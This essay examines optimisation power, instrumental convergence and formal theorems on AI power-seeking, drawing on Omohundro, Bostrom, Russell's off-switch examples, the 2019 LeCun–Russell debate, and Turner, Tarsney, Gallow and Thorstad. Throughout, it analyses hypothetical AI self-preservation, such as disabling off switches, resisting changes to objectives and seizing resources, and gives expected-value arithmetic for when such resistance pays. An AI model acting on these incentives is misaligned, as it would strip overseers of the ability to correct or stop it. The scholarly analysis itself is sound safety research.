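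A chess engine both searches and controls. It can test thousands of moves inside its model of the game, where a blunder has no effect on the real board, but it cannot take back a move it has played. An observer judges the search by how good the chosen move is according to the model, and the control by what happens in the game. These two judgements rarely differ for a chess engine, because its model contains the exact rules. The club's system has an imperfect model of the server, so a plan that looks excellent in its search could fail because the model is wrong about what a command does.

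A plant is like a very complicated thermostat in that it achieves difficult things although no part of it seems to represent a target. Demski thinks an AI of this kind could optimise powerfully for the wrong thing, but not by planning a betrayal in advance. For example, it might regain access to a server whenever it lost it, because that habit had worked in training, without considering what the access was for.

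Demski does not formally define selection or control, and suspects that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. He observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. If he is right about this, developers who want systems that handle complicated, unrepeatable events will often end up with systems that plan.

### What "relentless" adds

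People often picture a powerful optimiser as relentless. The word combines three properties: the system maximises instead of stopping when the result is good enough, its task has no end point, and it gives no weight to anything its objective omits. A system can have any of these without the others.

The following systems all optimise by Flint's definition, but they differ in whether they maximise, whether their task ends, and whether they consider anything beyond their target. A thermostat does not maximise, since it turns the heater off when the room is warm enough. Its task has no end point, and it does not take the heating bill into account. A chess engine looks for the strongest move it can find, even when a weaker one would win, but its task ends with the game. Flint's square-root program stops when its remaining error is negligible. His builders stop when the house matches the plan,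 and most builders would also care about each other's safety, which the plan does not mention.

Disregard for what the objective omits comes closest of the three properties to following from optimisation itself. Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that a system can create order in one place only by releasing disorder elsewhere. For example, forcing a switch into the right position gives off at least a little heat. An agent that cared equally about every detail of the universe would have nowhere to put the disorder, so it could not optimise at all.

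Every optimiser must therefore neglect something, but it could neglect waste heat rather than people. An optimiser may also care about things that an observer's chosen objective leaves out. Suppose a chess player nearly always wins but refuses to cheat. She is an optimiser of winning by any of the definitions, but it would be wrong to infer that she cares only about winning.

Bits also don't measure how relentlessly a system pursues its objective. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell around a star to collect energy so that it can keep checking that the coin is gone. It has exerted about 1 bit of optimisation, while the program that prints alternating digits exerts nearly ten million bits and then stops.

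Legg and Hutter's score comes closer to implying relentlessness, because an agent with the highest possible score would have to maximise expected reward. But a real system could score well by doing well enough in most environments. So evidence that a system is a powerful optimiser, by any of the three definitions, isn't evidence that it will be relentless. Whether it will be depends on what it is optimising and what else guides its choices.

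### Whether optimisation power creates an agent

Some forecasts expect a tool to become an agent simply by getting better at optimising. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search processes, and suggested that it might be better to create agents on purpose.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent, one that acts in many different settings. Its reason is that the world can correct an agent's beliefs, but a new desire has to come from an existing desire or an outside influence. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad comes to want it. AlphaZero's desire concerns only the pieces on a digital board. However well it plays, that desire can lead to a desire to move a pawn but never to a desire to make paperclips. If AlphaZero instead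 wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

The argument is convincing for a program like AlphaZero, but less so about what a search can produce. Bostrom's warning covered searches for internal plans and for solutions to a user's problem, and such a search might find a candidate that is itself an agent. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* accepts that outside influences, such as a programmer or natural selection, can create broader desires, and training is also an outside influence. Filan worries that developers might use reinforcement learning to select a controller without realising that it does its own optimising, by a standard that has so far correlated with the reward. This can happen without AlphaZero's desires broadening, because the training process is building a different system.

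A related disagreement concerns what a system has learned when it avoids danger. The physicist Max Tegmark described a computer game in which a character earns reward by saving sheep but can be killed by a wolf, and he concluded that the computer learns to preserve the character's life. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* replies that the computer has only learned a sequence of moves and would not avoid other predators in the maze. That may be true of a system trained on one maze with one wolf, but a system trained on thousands of mazes with many predators might well avoid a new predator. Experiments could check this.

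A tool may also have been a general agent from the start without anyone noticing. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce pig iron from ore. At first it knows so little that it seems specialised. Its goal stays the same, but as it becomes more intelligent, it discovers how much that goal covers. It learns that there is ore under people's homes, and starts planning how to remove the people and deal with their resistance.

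According to the paper, people are unlikely to build such a machine by mistake. But no mistake is needed now that companies deliberately build agents to carry out instructions in many settings. As the chess club's system learns more about the server, it can find new things to do there without acquiring a new final goal.

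## How power becomes useful to a system that does not want it

Time, money, computing power and control of one's own off switch are useful for almost any task. A system that looks for better ways to do its task may therefore try to get more of them, even if it does not value them for their own sake. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do this unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. He called such tendencies drives, although they follow from a system's goals and are not urges.

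Words like "want" and "fear" can mislead. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) says readers can take them as metaphors. An agent that can carry out complicated plans to maximise its objective function will act as if it had fears and goals, and his argument does not depend on whether it really has them.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental goals

Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, keeping current final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Omohundro lists nearly the same items and adds that self-improving systems will clarify their goals, behave more like the rational agents of economics, and protect whatever they use to measure success. A chess robot with a false count of its wins, for example, could easily choose badly.

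Self-preservation can lead a system to do much more than delete a shutdown command. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function doesn't penalise murder. It also has reasons to defend itself against hackers and to spread copies of itself across several places. Omohundro thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

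An agent has a reason to keep its final goals because a future version with different goals would work towards something else. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Bostrom and Omohundro both allow exceptions. Bostrom's agent might adopt a final goal of honouring its agreements, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Omohundro suggests that a system that had run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products if the alternative was shutdown.

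Cognitive enhancement is useful because a better decision-maker is more likely to reach its goal, and an improvement made early helps with later decisions too. But a botched improvement could alter the goal. Omohundro expects systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, whereas *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. Intelligence also takes resources, and Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

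Better technology lets an agent achieve more of its goal with the same inputs. A chess robot, for example, has reason to develop a more efficient search algorithm, because it needs to develop the algorithm only once and can then use it in every game. Bostrom adds that the agent must also consider the effort and resources needed to learn a new technology and integrate it with what it already has.

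Acquiring resources is the instrumental goal closest to power in the ordinary sense. Omohundro's chess robot could use more computers to run its search and money to hire chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to defend it. He accepts that an agent might not find the effort worthwhile if it had no easy way to acquire resources or if its rivals had already secured them.

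Whether each item on the lists is useful therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as its goal. Bostrom claims only that these instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and mathematicians have since tried to prove how wide the range is. He also warns that knowing an agent has a reason to acquire resources is not enough to predict how it will do so.

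### The coffee robot's arithmetic

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sums up the argument about survival: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He has also described the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Solving the model means finding the action in each state that gives the highest expected total reward.

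A small version has three states. The robot has yet to deliver the coffee, has delivered it, or is off. The robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. Someone switches it off before it delivers the coffee with probability 0.01, and otherwise it always succeeds. Before setting out, the robot can disable its off switch or leave it alone.

Leave the switch alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

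Disable the switch: 1 × 1 = 1

The difference is tiny, but a robot that always takes the action with the highest expected reward will act on it. Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.02 for interfering with the switch. Disabling it is then worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the robot leaves it alone. In general, this robot disables the switch only when

chance of shutdown × reward still to come > penalty

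Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it can earn no more reward, so it has no reason to disable the switch, even if doing so carries no penalty.

| Situation | Expected further reward if it leaves the switch alone | Expected further reward if it disables the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery, no penalty | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| Before delivery, penalty of 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
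| After delivery, no penalty | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| After delivery, penalty of 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | Leave alone |

None of these numbers measures a desire to survive or to be in charge, so removing such a desire from the robot would not change them. Without a penalty, the robot would still disable the switch. The main advantage of the optimiser model is that it explains why removing ambition does not remove the incentive to gain power. The two models also make different predictions about what happens after the coffee is delivered. Of the two robots, only the one that valued control for its own sake would still have a reason to disable the switch.

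The example assumes that the robot chooses whatever maximises its expected reward, and that it knows the switch exists and what it does. A program that considers only legal chess moves, the case that Responsible Intelligent Systems addresses, does not evaluate any action that affects the switch.

### The debate of 2019

Russell used the coffee example against LeCun and Zador in the 2019 exchange about Scientific American's article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his version, in which the robot has a button that switches off the person who might switch it off. He wrote that the robot will press the button with "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". He is right on this point, because the incentive follows from the arithmetic without any built-in drive.

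Zador asked who had decided that attacking a person was the best solution. He argued that people might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves, which could put the coffee at greater risk. Russell answered that it was the best solution in the process he had defined. Both were right, because Zador was describing a different process. If a robot that tampers with its switch has a 5% chance of being caught and scrapped before it delivers the coffee, tampering is worth 0.95 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99. But a robot that could get this risk below 1% would tamper. So whether the risk of retaliation would restrain an AI depends on how powerful the AI is compared with the people around it, which is an empirical question.

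Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't have to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The penalty in the table is such a safeguard, and it removes the incentive, so LeCun was right that designers can, in principle, do this by adding a term to the objective.

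The same arithmetic shows how a safeguard could fail. A penalty of 0.02 is too small if the chance of shutdown rises to 5%, or if the coffee is worth 10 instead of 1. The penalty also has to cover every way of preventing shutdown, so the designers have to know how to specify them all. If it applies only to tampering with the switch, the robot can lock the kitchen door to keep people out and still expect a reward of 1.

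Russell illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would drive at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger added that it must obey the speed limit, it would swerve through traffic, accelerating and braking as hard as it could, and might push other cars aside. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), Russell considers it impossible to include every goal and exception in a reward function and weight them correctly.

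The coffee example cannot show whether Russell is right about that. In *Human Compatible*, he accepts that engineers can find many of a self-driving car's faults in simulators and over millions of miles of driving with professionals ready to take over. He doubts that they could test a superintelligent system this way when its effects would span the whole world. Designers don't need a perfect objective if they can find their mistakes before those mistakes do much harm, so the need for one depends largely on how much damage the first serious mistake would do.

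Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, asked why anyone would build machines whose values differed from ours. Russell replied that people did so all the time, for example when social media companies built systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, answered that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He thought this showed that people can correct objectives when problems appear. Russell took it as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's system could not understand that a correction was coming, so the example is weak evidence about systems that could.

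### Correcting a system that expects the correction

LeCun thought that controlling machines would be much easier than controlling people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can influence people only through education and laws. He proposed that autonomous systems should have a trainable part in their objective, so that the people in charge could teach them to behave well. He hoped he and Russell agreed on several points, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

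A small change to the coffee example shows how a system might make itself hard to modify. Suppose the robot scores 1 for each morning's coffee and has ten mornings of work ahead. It learns that its owners will change its objective from coffee to tea after the fifth morning. By its present objective, accepting the change is worth 5 and preventing it is worth 10. A penalty of 0.02 was enough when shutdown was unlikely, but the penalty would now have to exceed 5 to stop the robot from preventing the change. The robot resists for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refuses to learn checkers.

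Designers could instead give the robot the same reward, 1, for being off as for delivering coffee. It would then expect 1 whether or not it disabled the switch, so it would have no reason to disable the switch or to protect it. If the reward for being off were more than 1, the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off. The philosopher Thornley describes the shutdown problem as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Rewarding shutdown makes it hard to meet all of these conditions at once.

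In the debate, Russell used the fossil-fuel industry as an example of resistance to correction. He described corporations as maximisers of a fixed objective, profit, and said that oil companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against attempts to limit it. The example shows that a powerful organisation can defend a harmful objective against people who want to change it. It is weaker evidence that an agent without ambition would do the same, because the people in oil companies had their own reasons to protect their income and position.

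Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the exchange, thought future AI systems might be intelligent enough to foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun answered that people who could build such systems could also build similarly powerful ones to set the objectives. He compared this to a training method in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the generator ends up producing the same kind of output every time. This is a difficulty for LeCun's proposal, but it concerns the methods of the time and doesn't rule out a workable AI supervisor.

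LeCun had also suggested building specialised machines to neutralise rogue ones, arguing that a specialised machine always beats a general one with similar computing resources. This would also make interference less worthwhile, as in Zador's argument. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defenders would have weapons and might have bad objectives themselves. LeCun instead compared them to a police force with authority only over AI. Neither side had evidence about how such a contest would go.

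LeCun's most important empirical claim was that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance on an objective and then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not deviate spontaneously. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for its objective in the real world. AI agents now devise their own ways of completing long tasks on computers, so that part of his claim is out of date. He could still be right that training on an objective doesn't make a system pursue it. If so, the coffee robot's calculation would apply only to whatever goals the trained system does have.

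Bengio agreed with LeCun that people must be able to update objectives. But he worried that more powerful agents could more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and that each flaw would do more damage and leave people less time to react. He also suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, which the coffee example cannot settle. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept a 0.1% chance of failure when human survival was at stake.

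### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

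Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that coffee would benefit its owner, worth +1 to her, and a 20% chance that it would harm her, worth −1. Fetching the coffee at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the robot waits, and she knows what is good for her, she will stop it only when the coffee would do harm. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the robot does not disable its off switch.

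The robot with the fixed objective treated the 0.01 chance of shutdown as bad luck. Here, the owner's hand on the switch is evidence that making the coffee would be a mistake. If she pressed the switch at random, her pressing it would not be evidence of anything, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Waiting can still be the better choice if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth 0.8 − e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.2. But a robot that was certain the coffee was worth +1 would have nothing to learn from her. It would expect 1 from acting and only 1 − e from waiting, so even a small chance of error would make it bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off.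 *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The result depends on the robot having the person's welfare as its final goal and remaining unsure what that person wants. Developers would still have to find a way to train that goal into it. In the model, the robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident, so a robot that had learned the wrong preferences and stopped doubting them would have the same reason to disable its switch as one with a fixed objective.

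## How far the theorems on power-seeking reach

The coffee robot's goal gave it a reason to disable its off switch, but Bostrom's thesis covers a very wide range of goals, so collecting examples cannot establish it. A proof would have to show that most possible goals give an agent a reason to gain or keep power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Philosophers who criticise it mostly dispute its implications for AI systems rather than its mathematics.

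### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Call the outcomes Off, A, B and C. An observer who has no idea what the agent wants assigns them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in random order. Off gets the highest value in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, so an agent that always heads for its best outcome will stay on in the other 18, or three times in four. The agent doesn't have to dislike being off, since even if Off is worth 3, it will stay on to get the outcome worth 4.

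Turner and colleagues reach a more general result through symmetry. If an assignment of values makes Off the best outcome, swapping the values of Off and A makes A the best outcome, and the agent stays on. Each assignment that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on, so at most half of the rearrangements of any set of values favour shutdown. The argument works when the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow the other, once some outcomes have swapped labels.

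One example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, an agent judged only on its average reward over the long run does best by avoiding the ghost, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

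The paper defines power as the best that an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s under R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2. Being able to choose A, B or C and remain there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

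That 3/4 is an amount of reward, while the earlier "three times in four" was a share of goals, and the two can differ. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because a few reward functions with very large gains can raise the average, but each counts only once towards a majority. So it isn't true by definition that most goals favour the more powerful position.

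Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be much more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. Turner (2022) went further in his doctoral thesis, inferring that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours. That inference holds only if the goals of real systems resemble a random draw from the possible goals.

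### Agents that miss the best action

The theorem is about agents that find the best action available, which trained systems rarely do. But Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many procedures that are not optimal. The procedure must be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

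For example, an agent might pick at random between the two outcomes it values most. Off is one of those two in half of the assignments, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it stays on three times in four. An agent that sought its worst outcome, or chose among all four with equal probability, would stay on just as often. The proportion depends on how many outcomes involve staying on and how many involve shutting down, not on the agent's intelligence. It would be different for a system that accepted shutdown whatever else it wanted, because swapping the values of the other outcomes would not change its choice.

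### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* looks for a version of the claim that does not depend on agents collecting reward at every step. It uses decision trees, which set out an agent's choices, chance events and the outcomes. The agent may value the outcomes in any way, and it makes the choices with the highest expected utility.

From each point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries. If it can choose A or B, it can have A for certain, B for certain, or any mixture, such as a coin toss between them. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, leaves every pattern of utilities possible, and almost surely produces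 an agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The result depends on what "more power" means:

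| Notion of power | A position gives more power when it offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to vary each one in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once some outcomes have swapped labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once some outcomes have swapped labels | Strict |

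Survival usually gives an agent more power by inclusion. A surviving agent can do nothing, which produces roughly the lottery it would have faced if destroyed, or it can do something else. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. More money or computing power might improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted, which is closer to interiority. If so, any agent with preferences would take at least a small risk to get it.

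In practice, most actions close off some possibilities as they open others. If the chess club's system deletes the shutdown command, it keeps its access to the server but can no longer finish the season with the engineer's trust. Deleting the command and leaving it in place therefore each allow some outcomes that the other rules out.

Swapping labels allows more comparisons but can make them less useful for prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first path gives a 1/2 chance of A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The second path offers a choice of two lotteries, both of which make B more likely than A and leave C at 1/6. The second path gives more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer A to B will avoid it, agents that prefer B to A will take it, and a random agent is equally likely to be either.

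Some positions can't be ranked unless we know the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, an agent in the veto position rules out one, and one of the other three occurs at random. An agent in the boost position raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers the veto because it expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, prefers the boost because it expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. The position most agents would choose therefore depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please. No ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict the choices of random agents in general.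 A forecaster has to know something about where the goals come from, and the convergence argument was appealing because it seemed to work without this knowledge.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. With that power, it would not have to choose between a veto and a boost, because it could bring about its favourite outcome. No other position can be better for it, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. He thinks we may learn little from convergence when there are many agents of similar strength and seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having.

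The argument that AI will seek power is much stronger for a superintelligent system that could overpower all opposition than for a chess club's AI assistant. Forecasters who disagree about AI power-seeking may actually disagree about whether any single system will ever be that powerful.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and will not give way, power becomes scarce, and an agent's search for it threatens others.

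### Useful power and pursued power

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help most agents, many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

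Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a further step and gives each claim a name:

1. Goal Realization: power would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

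Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue some power, since he wants to be paid every month. Few people rob banks, and fewer still seek control over the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

The chess club's system could stop at any of these points too. Control of the server might help it manage the games, but it might not bother to seek it. Or it might ask the engineer for another week and accept a refusal. A forecaster needs to know what else the system cares about, and how much, to predict that it will delete the command or do something much worse.

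Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may also care at least a little about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because war would harm them. An AI system that could win with little harm to itself would have only its values to restrain it.

Some people expect a superintelligent agent to pursue power because doing so would have little downside for it. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about downsides such as a guilty conscience, which only some agents would feel, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

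### Gallow's narrower list

Gallow also tests convergence directly, by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires and asking which choices they would make rational. Unlike in the four-outcome example, he lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as which one it reaches. In a single decision between two acts, random desires are then equally likely to favour either act. He finds only three general biases.

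One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has many possible results, the agent's likes and dislikes among them tend to cancel out, so the act is seldom its favourite or its least favourite. It's unclear whether this bias makes an attack on humanity more likely. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to get rid of them would depend on how they responded.

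Another bias favours keeping present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose A or B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Changing them leads to one result, while keeping them leaves a choice of two. If the agent's values for these three results are independent random draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, because most random agents could prefer to keep their desires even if changing them would not be irrational.

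The bias that remains in Gallow's analysis is towards acts that allow more choices later. The same effect explains the count of Off, A, B and C. In one of his examples, an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. Even if the first prize is as likely as any other to be the favourite, most random agents will wait.

But an agent can prefer later choices without preferring survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow shows that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it would probably play, because many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option. His list therefore omits self-preservation, better technology and more resources, although these can sometimes overlap with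 later choices.

He concludes that these biases are at best weak support for expecting catastrophe, and he warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. His own theorems are less reassuring than this comparison suggests. An agent with random desires and four options has at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing each of them. If one of the four were catastrophic, few people would accept that risk. Tarsney also says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

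### How much depends on random goals

Giving the agent scruples does not answer the theorem, because a scruple is mathematically just another pattern of values. Tarsney points out that someone who doesn't know an agent's basic preferences has no reason to think an aversion to seeking power more likely than an attraction to it. Among agents with random values, competing values would restrain some and lead others to seek power. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is evidence against the theorem's relevance only because human values are not random, so his objection depends on how AI systems get their values.

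He gives another example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and applying the theorem means considering a version of him with those values reversed. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping would be one of four options, and three quarters of the rearrangements of his values would make a crime his favourite. The count is the same as for Off, A, B and C, but it doesn't make him any likelier to commit a crime. The number of bad things he could value is no evidence of how easily he could have come to value them.

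The reply is that he had an upbringing that reliably produced such values, and an AI system may not have had anything equivalent. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons, which he takes as evidence that language models are less literal-minded than critics fear. The exchange shows that the model could recognise values that its instructions had left out, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do as an agent under pressure to get results.

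Thorstad also asks whether designers could use the counting argument to make agents safer by replacing the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If staying on leads to three outcomes and Dreamland contains nine, an agent with random values will find its best outcome in Dreamland three times in four. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go there, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Or the defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one flock and counting another. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the number of states matters only if the agent's goals give it a reason to care about the differences between them.

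The answer has some force for goals about the outside world. A system that wants to win chess matches would place almost no value on any of the nine sheep-counting states, and it can win more matches by staying on. For that large class of goals, the conclusion about shutdown holds without the count, but only if the goal is unfinished and shutdown would interfere with it, as in the coffee example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar argument. It treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever the agent wants, and derives the direction of the incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

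Even a reliable tendency to avoid shutdown would not show that an agent would harm anyone. Thorstad observes that a system might stay on to save the whales or to benefit humanity. Resistance to shutdown makes a harmful agent much harder to stop, but the theorem does not establish whether an agent is harmful.

### Turner's later view

Turner has become a sharp critic of applying his theorem to trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier essay about the result, calling the essay "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in training, and he referred readers to *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argues that trained systems will not come to value reward above all else. He thought the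 later work on retargetable procedures treated reward more realistically.

A footnote in the revised paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, states the assumption that a reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals. It gives chess with a reward only for victory as a case where this is roughly true, and adds that in other cases it is not. The proof still holds for any agent that chooses by its own utility function. Applying it to a trained system would require finding out whether the system has such a function and which functions its training makes likely.

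## Many goals, limited goals and goals with an end

The coffee robot and the chess robot each have a single goal, and some critics say that no intelligent machine would have only one. In a comment that ArtsJournal carried in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system that turned people into paperclips because it was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid".

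In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker (2019) discusses an AI that has to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people who could build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that an AI that could rewire brains would make elementary misunderstandings. In his view, engineers can't forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, because intelligence is that ability.

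But the flood doesn't require a misunderstanding. The dam's AI might know about the town and have no goal that a flood would hinder. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, accepts that making only paperclips would be stupid for a human, who would sacrifice life, love and variety, but the machine doesn't value those things. Pinker writes in the same essay that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". If so, intelligence helps a system balance the goals it has, but doesn't give it the goal of keeping a town dry. His point about designers is stronger, because engineers usually build machines to meet several requirements.

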